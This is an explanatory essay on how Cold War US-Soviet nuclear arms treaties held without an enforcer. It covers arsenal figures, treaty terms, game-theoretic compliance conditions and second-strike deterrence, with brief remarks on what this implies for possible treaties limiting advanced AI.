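# How Cold War nuclear arms treaties enforced themselves, and whether limits on advanced AI could

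## The treaties and the weapons they limited

Between 1972 and 1993 the United States and the Soviet Union (Russia after 1991) signed six main agreements that limited their nuclear weapons or their defences against them. The United States and Russia signed two more, in 2002 and 2010. For most of those years the two governments were adversaries with thousands of warheads ready for use against each other, and no court or world authority could have punished either of them for a breach. Governments that wanted to limit advanced artificial intelligence by treaty would be in much the same position, which makes the nuclear agreements worth examining in some detail. The weapons come first because different treaties counted different parts of them.

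### The weapons

Arms negotiators reserved the word "strategic" for weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union could use to strike each other's homeland from intercontinental range. Both countries had three ways of delivering them. One was the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based rocket whose engines burn for the first few minutes of flight. Its payload then coasts through space and falls on the target. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set the minimum range for an ICBM at 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union (text published by the Federation of American Scientists).

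Most ICBMs stood in silos, concrete shafts in the ground. A silo partly protects a missile from blast, but it cannot move, so an enemy can learn its position in peacetime and a satellite can count it. A missile on a truck or railway car is harder to hit and harder to count. The Pentagon's survey *Soviet Military Power*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the Soviet SS-25 as the first road-mobile ICBM in operational service. *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, a set of tables compiled by Norris and Cochran at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, lists 45 SS-25s at the end of 1985 and 170 at the end of 1989.

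A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) works like an ICBM, but it is launched from a submarine that the other side has difficulty finding. Heavy bombers are much slower, taking hours to reach their targets, and an attacker can destroy them on their runways if they do not take off in time. But a commander can call back a bomber, unlike a ballistic missile. Bombers carried gravity bombs, short-range missiles and, from the 1980s, cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets.

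The warhead is the nuclear explosive, and the launcher is the silo, truck or submarine tube that fires the missile. As long as each missile carried one warhead, a count of launchers was also a count of warheads. That changed in 1970, when the United States began to deploy MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The American silo-based Minuteman III carried up to three warheads. The Poseidon submarine missile and later versions of the Soviet SS-18, a very large silo-based ICBM, carried up to ten.

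The treaties also limited one kind of defensive weapon, the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. An ABM system consists of radars that track incoming warheads, interceptor missiles that destroy them, and launchers for the interceptors. The 1972 ABM Treaty limited all three.

### Two arsenals of different shape

By 1980 each side could have destroyed the other's cities many times over, but the two sides had spread their warheads very differently. The figures below are Norris and Cochran's for the end of that year, with the shares rounded.

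| | US launchers | US warheads | US share | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads | Soviet share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | 2,144 | 20% | 1,398 | 5,002 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 592 | 4,896 | 46% | 990 | 1,910 | 26% |
| Bombers | 376 | 3,568 | 34% | 157 | 568 | 8% |
| Total | 2,022 | 10,608 | | 2,545 | 7,480 | |

The Soviet Union kept two thirds of its warheads on land-based missiles, while the United States kept only a fifth there and nearly half on submarines. American submarines carried more than two and a half times as many warheads as Soviet submarines, although the Soviet Union had far more submarine launch tubes.

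These are estimates, and the Soviet figures are less certain. Moscow published almost nothing about its forces, so Norris and Cochran had to assume that each Soviet missile carried as many warheads as it could or as the treaties attributed to it. The launcher count is solid, since Soviet archival papers used in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) give the same total of 1,398 ICBMs for 1980. The Pentagon's public warhead totals for the start of 1981 were lower, about 9,000 American and 7,000 Soviet, partly because it counted fewer bomber weapons. A smaller bomber count would only make the submarine share of the American force larger.

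The American force began with bombers alone. The Congressional Research Service (1981) dates the first fixed-site ICBMs to 1959 and the first missile submarines at sea to 1960. It says strategic requirements did not dominate the decision to have all three, which rivalry among the armed services did much to shape. By 1967 the United States had stopped adding launchers, with 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine tubes. It then multiplied the warheads on them, putting the largest share on submarines. After the first Poseidon patrol in 1971, American submarine warheads rose from 656 to 4,688 in six years, on the same number of tubes.

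Soviet planners had traditionally relied on large land-based missiles, which had room for more warheads once the technology became available. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Podvig recounts, Soviet military, industrial and political leaders fought so bitterly over the future of the force that the dispute became known as the "small civil war". They settled on multiple-warhead missiles in hardened silos, the first of which entered service in 1974. Soviet submarines got an equivalent missile about three years later, and even in 1980 most of their tubes held single-warhead missiles. In a 1980s paper printed in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, American intelligence analysts estimated that land- and submarine-based ballistic missiles carried well over 90 percent of Soviet intercontinental weapons, and they gave doctrinal, institutional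 and even personal reasons why Moscow would refuse to give them up.

The two countries' forces differed even more in daily operation. In the late 1980s, according to Norris and Cochran, the United States had 60 to 65 percent of its missile submarines at sea at any time and the Soviet Union had 15 to 20 percent. The Soviet Union kept no bombers on alert, but it could have fired more than 80 percent of its ICBMs within minutes. A cut in land-based missiles was therefore a much greater sacrifice for the Soviet Union than for the United States, while the reverse was true of submarine missiles. As a result, negotiators could seldom agree on equal limits for a given type of weapon.

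### The agreements in sequence

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements, which President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on the same day in May 1972. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement limited offensive weapons and was meant to last five years while talks continued. It froze ICBM launchers at the numbers that each side had in service or under construction, which the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Interim Agreement* (2021) puts at 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Each side could add submarine launchers up to a higher ceiling, but only by scrapping an older launcher for each new one. The agreement did not cover bombers or mobile ICBMs, though neither side had mobile ICBMs yet.

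The two sides next agreed on equal ceilings, at Vladivostok in November 1974. According to the Aerospace Corporation's account of the SALT II talks, the framework allowed each side up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could be systems with MIRVs. The two sides did not turn the framework into a treaty until June 1979, and the US Senate never approved it.

The United States and the Soviet Union turned from strategic weapons to shorter-range land-based missiles in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a whole class of them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, limited warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carried them. START II, signed in January 1993, would have cut the remaining warheads by about half and removed MIRVs from land-based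 missiles, but it never took effect. Russia declared itself free of its START II commitments on 14 June 2002, one day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance*.

| Agreement | Signed | Entered into force | What it limited | Main number | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty (SALT I) | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | Defences against strategic missiles | 100 interceptors at one site for each side (two such sites before a 1974 protocol) | US withdrew, 13 June 2002 |
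| Interim Agreement (SALT I) | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | ICBM and submarine missile launchers | ICBMs: 1,054 US, 1,618 Soviet. Submarine tubes: up to 710 US, 950 Soviet | Five-year term ran out, Oct 1977 |
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | **Never** | Strategic missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 each, to fall to 2,250 | US gave up voluntary observance in 1986 |
| INF Treaty | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Zero | US withdrew, 2 Aug 2019 |
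| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | Deployed strategic missiles, bombers and their warheads | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired, 5 Dec 2009 |
| START II | 3 Jan 1993 | **Never** | Deployed strategic warheads; MIRVs on ICBMs | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads | Russia renounced it, 14 June 2002 |
| New START | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | Deployed strategic missiles, bombers and their warheads | 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers | Expired, 5 Feb 2026 |

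The table omits the 2002 agreement, often called the Moscow Treaty, which set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads for the end of 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* points out that the treaty had no counting rules or verification provisions of its own. New START replaced it before the end of 2012, but later lapsed without a successor, Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

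### What it means to keep a treaty, check it and leave it

A signed treaty binds its parties in full only when it enters into force, which happens when they exchange ratifications. Each country ratifies by its own procedure, which in the United States requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Governments have often kept to limits before they became law, and to some that never became law. In May 1972 the American and Soviet delegations agreed that, while ratification was pending, neither side would do anything the new agreements prohibited. In 1985 the White House announced that it would dismantle a missile submarine to stay under a ceiling in SALT II, which had been signed six years earlier but not approved by the Senate.

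Whether a country's conduct complies with a treaty depends on how exactly the parties have defined the treaty's terms. In the 1972 documents held by the Aerospace Corporation, both sides promised not to "significantly" enlarge their missile silos, and they defined this in writing as a limit of 10 to 15 percent. They also agreed not to convert launchers for light ICBMs into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation would not accept a common definition of "heavy". The American delegation then announced its own definition in a unilateral statement, which did not bind the Soviet Union. Later treaties had longer definitions. START I, in the US State Department's copy, even specifies that a missile in a launch canister begins to count as an ICBM when it first leaves the plant that put it there.

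Verification means finding out whether the other party complies. Under the 1972 agreements each side did this with its "national technical means", which were its own satellites, radars and listening posts. Each promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide weapons from them. Neither side sent inspectors to the other's territory until the INF Treaty. A government that suspected a breach could take it to the Standing Consultative Commission, a body of American and Soviet delegates. The commission could discuss complaints and work out procedures, but it could not rule against either side.

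Withdrawing from a treaty under its terms is lawful, unlike breaching it. Under Article VIII of the Interim Agreement, a party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It had to describe those events, but it alone judged them. The ABM Treaty had a similar clause, as Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* notes, and the United States used it in December 2001.

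So a government that wanted to exceed a limit could leave after six months, or cheat and face only its rival's response. Yet through the 1970s both sides stayed within the 1972 ICBM ceilings. By Norris and Cochran's count, the United States held at exactly 1,054 launchers, and the Soviet total peaked at 1,587 before it fell. Both governments still competed hard in areas the ceilings did not cover, and their combined strategic warheads rose from about 10,400 in 1972 to about 18,100 in 1980.

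Numbers like these fit more than one explanation. Each government may have kept to the limit because a breach would have hurt its own interests, or neither may have had much use for more launchers once it could put more warheads on the ones it had. Thomas Schelling, the economist who helped found arms control theory, thought the 1972 agreements suited both sides because they made a disarming first strike (an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used) extremely difficult and left both countries open to retaliation. The historian Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that this explanation is insufficient, because leaders in both capitals also wanted to contain troubles that threatened their joint dominance, including the spread of nuclear weapons and restlessness among their allies. An agreement is self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep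 it because of how the other would respond to a breach. On either view, the 1972 agreements met that definition only if the two rivals, who trusted each other very little, had something to lose if the limits ended.

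## How an agreement can hold without an enforcer

A government and its rival can each comply with a treaty or cheat, so there are four possible outcomes. Whether the government has something to lose when the treaty ends depends on how it ranks them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, assigns each outcome a number called a payoff. Payoffs have no unit and show only how strongly a government prefers one outcome to another.

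### The four payoffs

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to limit a weapon. T, for temptation, is a state's payoff when it cheats while the other complies. C is its payoff when both comply, and R is its payoff when both ignore the limit and race. S, for sucker, is its payoff when it complies while the other cheats.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | C for both | S for A, T for B |
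| **A cheats** | T for A, S for B | R for both |

The agreement has a point only if both states rank C above R. If either would rather race, they have no common interest to realise, a situation that *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) calls Deadlock.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side ranks the outcomes T, C, R, S, from best to worst. A does better by cheating whatever B does. If B complies, A gets T instead of C, and if B cheats, A gets R instead of S. The same is true for B, so both cheat and end up with R, although both prefer C.

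In the assurance game, C ranks above T, and each state wants to comply as long as it expects the other to. The game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets some food, but less than a share of the stag, and the others get nothing.

Two states in an assurance game can still end up racing if they doubt each other. Suppose a state's payoff is 3 if both comply (C), 2 if it cheats while the other complies (T), 1 if both race (R) and 0 if it complies while the other cheats (S). It should comply if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. If being cheated would be disastrous, so that S is −8, it needs to be at least 90 percent sure.

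*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used both games to explain why states that want only to be safe so often threaten each other. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, for example, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast and cut off its colonies. Jervis thought fear of a low S drove the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can withstand some loss from being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it reacts, and its restraint gives others less to fear.

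But some rivals are aggressive rather than afraid. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, contrasts 1914, when threats and insecurity led to war, with the 1930s, when war came even though Britain had taken full account of Germany's supposed security needs. An aggressive government may put T far above C, and its rival often cannot tell. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore the safer assumption for anyone designing a treaty, because an agreement that can survive between states that would gain from cheating can also survive between states that would not.

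### When the future outweighs the gain

A government that plays the prisoner's dilemma only once has no reason to comply. But rival governments face the same choice year after year, and one that cheats now may be worse off later. How much that later loss matters depends on δ, the weight a government gives to the next round. If δ is 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for 90 percent of the same payoff today, and a payoff two rounds away counts for 81 percent.

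Suppose that one state cheats, that its rival fails to answer for w rounds, and that both then race for good. The cheater receives T for w rounds and R in every round after that. Added up with the proper weights, this comes to [T(1 − δ^w) + Rδ^w] / (1 − δ). A state that complies receives C in every round, or C / (1 − δ) in total. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

δ^w ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

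On the right, T − C is what the cheater gains in each round before the other side responds, and T − R is how far its payoff falls afterwards. The left side shrinks as the delay w grows, so a long enough delay breaks any agreement in which T is above C. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for continuous time. His delay includes the time a state needs both to detect a breach and to respond. He points out that if states could do both instantly, cheating would bring no gain and there would be no enforcement problem.

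Let C be 3, R be 1 and δ be 0.9, so that complying for ever is worth 30. If T is 5, cheating is worth 28.7 when the rival responds after six rounds and 30.9 when it responds after seven, so the agreement holds with a delay of six rounds but not seven. The table gives the longest delay at which the agreement holds for a smaller and a much larger T. In the last column, the delay is random instead of fixed. Each round of cheating has the same chance of being discovered, and a race begins in the round after discovery.

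| T | (T − C) / (T − R) | Longest delay at which complying pays | Lowest chance of discovery per round at which complying pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.20 | 15 rounds | 3% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 6 rounds | 11% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1 round | 94% |

These payoffs are invented, and the six rounds do not represent six years, but the comparison between the rows carries over to real treaties. Slow, patchy monitoring is good enough when cheating brings little, but the other side has to catch nearly every breach almost at once when cheating brings a great deal.

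### Three ways to strengthen an agreement

Governments can reduce the gain from cheating through the forces they hold and the way they write the deal. A few hundred extra missiles gain a state little if its rival could still retaliate with ruinous effect. Jervis, following Schelling, recommends breaking one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct at every step and no single breach gains either side much. Oye adds that a state can buy defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, which lowers its own gain from cheating (T) and gives its rival less reason to fear being the only one that complies.

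A shorter delay between a breach and the response also helps. Better satellites can speed up detection, but governments must still agree on what counts as a breach and then decide to act. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on what made a missile "heavy". Oye notes that leaders may find it easier to win domestic support for a fixed policy than for one that changes with the rival's behaviour, and that arms suppliers and defence planners resist cancelling a weapon even when the rival has made a matching concession. Monitoring also carries a risk, because an inspector who can confirm compliance may also learn where to aim an attack.

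The response has to hurt the cheater and still be worth carrying out. With T at 5, a milder race in which R is 2 cuts the tolerable delay from six rounds to three, while a harsher one in which R is 0 extends it to eight. But if the race is so harsh that R falls below S, the injured state would rather put up with the breach than respond to it. Jervis identifies this as the game of Chicken, in which the side that can convincingly threaten a breakdown extracts concessions from the side that fears one. A threat to resume building missiles is believable because a government may well prefer racing to falling behind. A threat of nuclear war over fifty launchers is much less believable, because few governments would prefer war to falling behind by that many.

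Fearon assumes a permanent race for convenience, but a shorter punishment can work if it comes soon enough. A government that responds slowly needs a much longer punishment than a quick one to get the same result. In the example with T at 5, two rounds of racing cancel the cheater's gain if the rival responds after one round. Five rounds are needed if the rival takes three rounds to respond, and 21 if it takes six.

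An agreement holds only if both states pass the test, each with its own payoffs. Suppose a lopsided deal gives one state a C of 4 and the other a C of 2, with T and R still at 5 and 1. The favoured state would comply even with a delay of 13 rounds, but the other would comply only with a delay of two rounds or fewer, so the agreement would fail if the delay were any longer. Fearon concludes that, between equally powerful states, even-handed deals are easier to enforce. Such deals were hard to define because the American and Soviet arsenals were made up differently.

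### Where the argument can fail

The condition applies only if the response brings the cheater's payoff back down to R. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, study a model in which this does not happen. One state can secretly invest in arms, and each attempt has some chance of success. Success shifts the balance of power permanently, so the other state must then offer better terms or fight from a worse position. The cheater therefore ends up with a payoff above R. If that payoff is 2, the tolerable delay in the example falls to three rounds. If it is 3, the same as the payoff from complying, any delay makes cheating worthwhile.

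A treaty therefore has two time limits, and the shorter one applies. The first is w in the formula, the delay beyond which cheating pays even though the other side can still catch up. The second is the response window, the time from the start of a breach until the other side can no longer answer it effectively. If the payoffs would allow six rounds of delay but the cheater's lead becomes permanent after two, the other side has only two rounds to respond.

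Coe and Vaynman are fairly optimistic about enforcement itself. They argue that with enough monitoring, each side will detect and respond to the other's cheating immediately, so neither government needs to trust the other and it does not matter whether one of them is aggressive. That is a good answer to the worry about aggressive states, but it depends on their model's assumption that the expected amount of arming in any one period is small. The assumption suits missiles that come off a production line over several years, but not a weapon or an AI system that would give its owner a decisive advantage in one step.

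The two sides also have to keep interacting after a breach. Oye observes that adjusting military budgets resembles a repeated game, because each change is modest and leaves governments with similar choices the next year. A surprise attack, when technology favours the attacker, is closer to a game played once. If it succeeds, the victim may have no means left to impose R.

An agreement can also fail if both states know which round is the last. Cheating in that round carries no penalty, so both states cheat. Because both can foresee this, neither has a reason to comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. MIT OpenCourseWare's game theory lectures (2021) give the general result. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. If a single round has only one equilibrium, repeating it a fixed number of times produces that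 same outcome in every round.

A treaty with an expiry date can still hold despite this reasoning, because the two governments will go on watching each other after it lapses and may want another. Oye replies that governments generally do not know which round will be the last. The risk that dealings will end should instead be counted in δ. A 5 percent chance of ending in each round would lower δ from 0.9 to 0.855, and with T at 5 the tolerable delay would fall from six rounds to four.

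However, putting more weight on the future does not always help. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley models two parties who repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. The outcome in this model gets worse as further rounds become more likely, because a party that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise to keep accepting today's terms.

Even when the condition holds, the states may not reach an agreement. If each expects the other to race, both do best by racing, since R is better than S. Coe and Vaynman prove in the appendix to their paper that the outcome without a deal is always an equilibrium in their model. Peacemakers therefore have to change both states' expectations together. The same equilibrium makes the threat of a race credible, because a state that expects its rival to race will want to return to racing too.

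Patience can even delay a treaty. In Fearon's model, states first bargain over which deal to adopt, and the longer they expect a deal to last, the more they gain by holding out for better terms. In one version, with a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the average wait is almost 11 years. The model allows only two deals, and Fearon accepts that compromise offers could shorten the wait. Still, the five-year gap between the Vladivostok framework and SALT II is consistent with the kind of delay he describes.

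Several studies that Fearon reviews found that negotiators worried little about cheating and that states mostly kept their agreements. But he points out that governments have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect a deal to be unenforceable, so the treaties available for study are mainly those whose enforcement problems looked manageable. High compliance with those treaties is therefore weak evidence of how many useful treaties the fear of cheating prevented.

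*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (Wagner 1983) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually poor models of the international conflicts that scholars apply them to. Oye takes from Wagner the practical rule that anyone who sees cooperation should first check whether either side would have gained by cheating. The ICBM ceilings of 1972 need that check, because they would have held without any threat behind them if cheating (T) was no better for either side than mutual cooperation (C).

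### Why the right to leave can help

Security treaties contain few formal punishments, and the average agreement across all subjects has a withdrawal clause, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Barbara Koremenos's book on treaty design. In an earlier paper, Koremenos (2011) gives the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a striking example of a treaty that sets no penalty even though its members have strong reasons to cheat. She argues that the text omits penalties because members understand, without saying so, that cheating may be punished.

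*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy. A government cannot know whether a limit that suits it today will suit it in ten years. If it can leave, it risks less by joining and may accept stricter limits. And if its circumstances change so much that R rises above C, it can withdraw instead of cheating.

The notice period keeps states from using this freedom to cheat. Helfer (2019) points out in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that a state's obligations continue until its withdrawal takes effect. A state that leaves openly therefore receives C during the notice period and, if its rival uses the time to prepare, R afterwards. It never receives T, so it has no reason to leave as long as it prefers C to R. It can also revoke its notice before the withdrawal takes effect, which leaves some time to repair the agreement.

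Treaty makers appear to follow this logic. According to Helfer, Koremenos found that notice periods tend to be longer when a treaty's parties have an incentive to cheat. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) applies the same reasoning to environmental treaties, where a long wait makes sudden opportunism less likely.

But a notice period does not stop a state that keeps its plans secret. In the example with T at 5, a state that gave one round's notice and then raced would collect a total of 12, compared with 28.7 for a state that cheated for six rounds before its rival responded. A government set on gaining an advantage would choose secrecy, so the clause is useful only alongside monitoring. A state can also use the clause to bargain, by threatening to leave unless it gets better terms.

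The Interim Agreement's six-month notice period was short compared with the default in international law, which is twelve months where a treaty permits withdrawal but sets no period, according to *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016). Whether six months is enough depends on how much a departing state can build before its rival catches up. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union added about 16 mobile SS-25s every six months. A lead of 16 missiles would have mattered little when both sides had thousands of warheads. Six months' warning would offer much less protection if the departing state could lawfully prepare during that time and then gain a decisive lead within days of leaving.

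## How second-strike capability removes the reason to strike first

A few hundred extra missiles can give a state a significant advantage if its rival could not retaliate after an attack. In the early 1950s American planners could not count on being able to retaliate. The United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons in 1953 and the Soviet Union had 120, but American bombers would have flown to bases in Europe at the start of a war and stood close together there, beside their fuel. According to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, calculated that 120 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the B-47 bombers sent to those bases. An arsenal a tenth the size of the American one might therefore have been enough to cripple it.

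### Deterrence as the ability to strike back

A state deters a nuclear attack only if it can absorb the attack and still retaliate with damage that the attacker would find unacceptable. This is second-strike capability, and it depends much less on how many weapons a state owns than on how many would survive the attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) disputed the assumption of many commentators of the 1950s that any two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. The paper reached a wide readership when *Foreign Affairs* printed a version in January 1959.

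The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood at ten separate places in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million. With a thousand missiles aimed at each bomber, a given bomber's chance of surviving falls that low even if each missile has only a 1.4 percent chance of destroying it.

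Wohlstetter identified six hurdles that a retaliatory force had to clear, and surviving an attack was only one of them. The force also had to operate safely and affordably through years of peace, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker could study all six and concentrate on the one the force was least able to clear.

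The United States spent the next decade on these problems. It kept some bombers in the air at all times, and it gave up early missiles that could take longer to fuel than a Soviet missile would take to arrive. It replaced them with Minuteman missiles, which could be launched quickly from hardened silos, and Polaris submarines, which the Soviet Union was unlikely to find. Wohlstetter warned against treating either weapon as a complete solution, since people had made similar claims about the first ballistic missiles.

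### How the fear of an attack can cause one

While its bombers were still vulnerable, the United States planned to use them first. President Dwight Eisenhower told his military advisers that prudence required getting them into the air as soon as the Soviet Union showed signs of hostile action, because bombers that stayed on the ground might never take off. This was reasonable for the United States, but it became dangerous if Soviet leaders reasoned the same way. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that meteors could cause false images on both Soviet and American radars. If both sides sent up armed bombers in response, he said, the two formations would meet over the Arctic, and each side would take the other's bombers as proof of an attack.

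Wohlstetter compared two vulnerable nuclear powers to gunfighters in a Western, either of whom can kill the other by drawing first. Schelling (1980), in *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which dates from 1960, described how the fear of attack builds on itself. One side may attack because it expects to be attacked, and it may expect this only because it knows the other side has the same fear. This can happen even if neither side wants a war, as long as both believe that, if war comes, the side that starts it will do much better.

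If both gunfighters were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by drawing first. Schelling therefore called the balance between two nuclear powers stable only when neither could strike first and destroy the other's ability to retaliate. This means each side should want the other's weapons to be safe from attack. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, told the Senate that he was pleased the Soviet Union was making its forces invulnerable. When some senators asked why he did not prefer an enemy that the United States could disarm, he answered that Soviet leaders would consider attacking only if they feared an American attack on their own forces.

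The same reasoning changed how strategists judged weapons. Schelling classed a weapon as "good" if it could only hurt people and "bad" if it could destroy the other side's strategic forces, because only the second kind gives its owner a reason to strike first. Strategists call weapons and attacks aimed at those forces "counterforce". *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005; first published in 1960) likens two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages, in which each side's population guarantees its government's good behaviour.

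Schelling and Morton Halperin turned these ideas into a programme for negotiators in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. They thought the most dangerous feature of strategic weapons was the advantage they might give to whichever side started a war. They called deterrence stable when accidents, false alarms, political crises and new technology were unlikely to upset it. Later writers distinguished crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first even when it fears that war is near, from arms-race stability, in which neither has a strong reason to build more or better weapons.

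Arms control in this sense did not require disarmament. Schelling thought rivals might sensibly negotiate for fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones, depending on which made a first strike less attractive. It did not require trust either, because both governments would benefit from reducing the advantage of striking first, which made each afraid of the other.

### How much retaliation is enough

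To decide whether a force could do unacceptable damage in retaliation, planners need some idea of how much damage is unacceptable. In *Stability*, a secret American study written shortly before a conference with the Soviet Union on surprise attack, McRae, Lowry and Samson (1958) set two thresholds. An attack that killed 20 percent of a country's urban population was "critical", and one that killed 50 percent was "lethal", meaning that the country might never recover. They admitted that these numbers were arbitrary. In their model, a rational attacker would strike only if it could do critical damage while suffering less than that itself.

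Between 20 and 100 missiles would have to reach American cities to cause critical damage, and between 10 and 240 would have to reach Soviet ones, depending on the missiles' power and accuracy. Lethal damage would take about four times as many missiles against the United States and about six times as many against the Soviet Union. The first few dozen warheads would do a disproportionate share of the harm because they would hit the largest cities. McRae and colleagues concluded that, without almost perfect controls or an effective missile defence, the best available stability would come from fear of mutual annihilation.

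McNamara made a similar measure part of American policy and called it assured destruction. In 1965 he told Congress that the United States should be able, after absorbing a surprise attack, to destroy a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered the figures to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry. He used them to decide how large a force to buy and to justify refusing the armed services' requests for more. The figures did not describe the war plans, which still included attacks on Soviet nuclear forces.

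McNamara's Pentagon had also looked for a way to protect Americans if war came. Glenn Kent, then an Air Force general, spent most of a year on a study of every kind of damage limitation, from fallout shelters to missile defence, which he describes in *Thinking About America's Defense*. The study found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such programme with a larger attack, for less than the United States would spend building it. American policy then moved away from limiting damage and towards a secure second strike.

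Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which both sides have second-strike capability, so neither can start a nuclear war and escape ruin. Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute who favoured missile defence, added the word "mutual" in the early 1970s so that the initials would spell MAD. He thought it absurd for a government to choose to leave its own people exposed. Supporters of the policy later came to use the name too.

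### Counting the survivors

Suppose one side has N missile silos, its rival aims k warheads at each of them, and each warhead has a probability p of destroying its silo. The chance that a silo survives one warhead is 1 − p, and the chance that it survives all k is (1 − p)^k. The number of silos expected to survive is therefore

N(1 − p)^k

If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying its silo, then 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 40, silos should survive. The attacker has used 2,000 warheads to destroy 960 silos. The table shows how quickly the return on further warheads falls.

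| Warheads already aimed at each silo | Silos expected to survive | Further silos destroyed by 100 more warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 1 | 200 | 16 |
| 2 | 40 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.6 |

The row for two warheads shows how much a modest treaty breach would have helped an attacker. Suppose the attacker secretly builds 100 warheads beyond the agreed limit and uses them as a third shot at 100 of the silos. Only about four of those silos would have survived the first two warheads, and the third shot reduces that to 0.8. The breach destroys about three more silos, so the victim can retaliate from 37 instead of 40.

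The number of silos that survive depends on each warhead's kill probability. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, put the likely range at about 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.6, firing two warheads at each of a thousand silos would leave 160 intact, and 100 extra warheads would destroy about ten more. This calculation also assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. If the attacker has misjudged the strength of the silos or the accuracy of its missiles, its second warheads will tend to fail where the first ones did, and more silos will survive. No government could check its estimates beforehand with a real attack on that scale.

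The calculation leaves out submarines at sea, because an attacker cannot aim at a submarine it has not found. Norris and Cochran's warhead counts for 1980 and patrol rates for the late 1980s together imply that about 3,000 American warheads and 290 to 380 Soviet ones were at sea at any moment. Even the Soviet number was well above the 20 to 100 missiles that McRae and colleagues thought would do critical damage to the United States, though many of the Soviet warheads would have been smaller than those they assumed. But the Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land, so it had more reason than the United States to worry about accurate missiles.

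With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma payoff from cheating (T) was barely higher than the payoff from mutual compliance (C). To cut the survivors from 40 to 8, a cheater would have needed another 1,000 warheads, which would have taken two decades at a rate of 50 single-warhead missiles a year. A hundred missiles with ten warheads each would also have been enough, which is one reason counting launchers alone became inadequate. Even so, a rival would probably have had years to notice a programme of that size and respond. The cheater would also still have faced the submarines, so a breach would not have been worthwhile even if monitoring was slow and imperfect.

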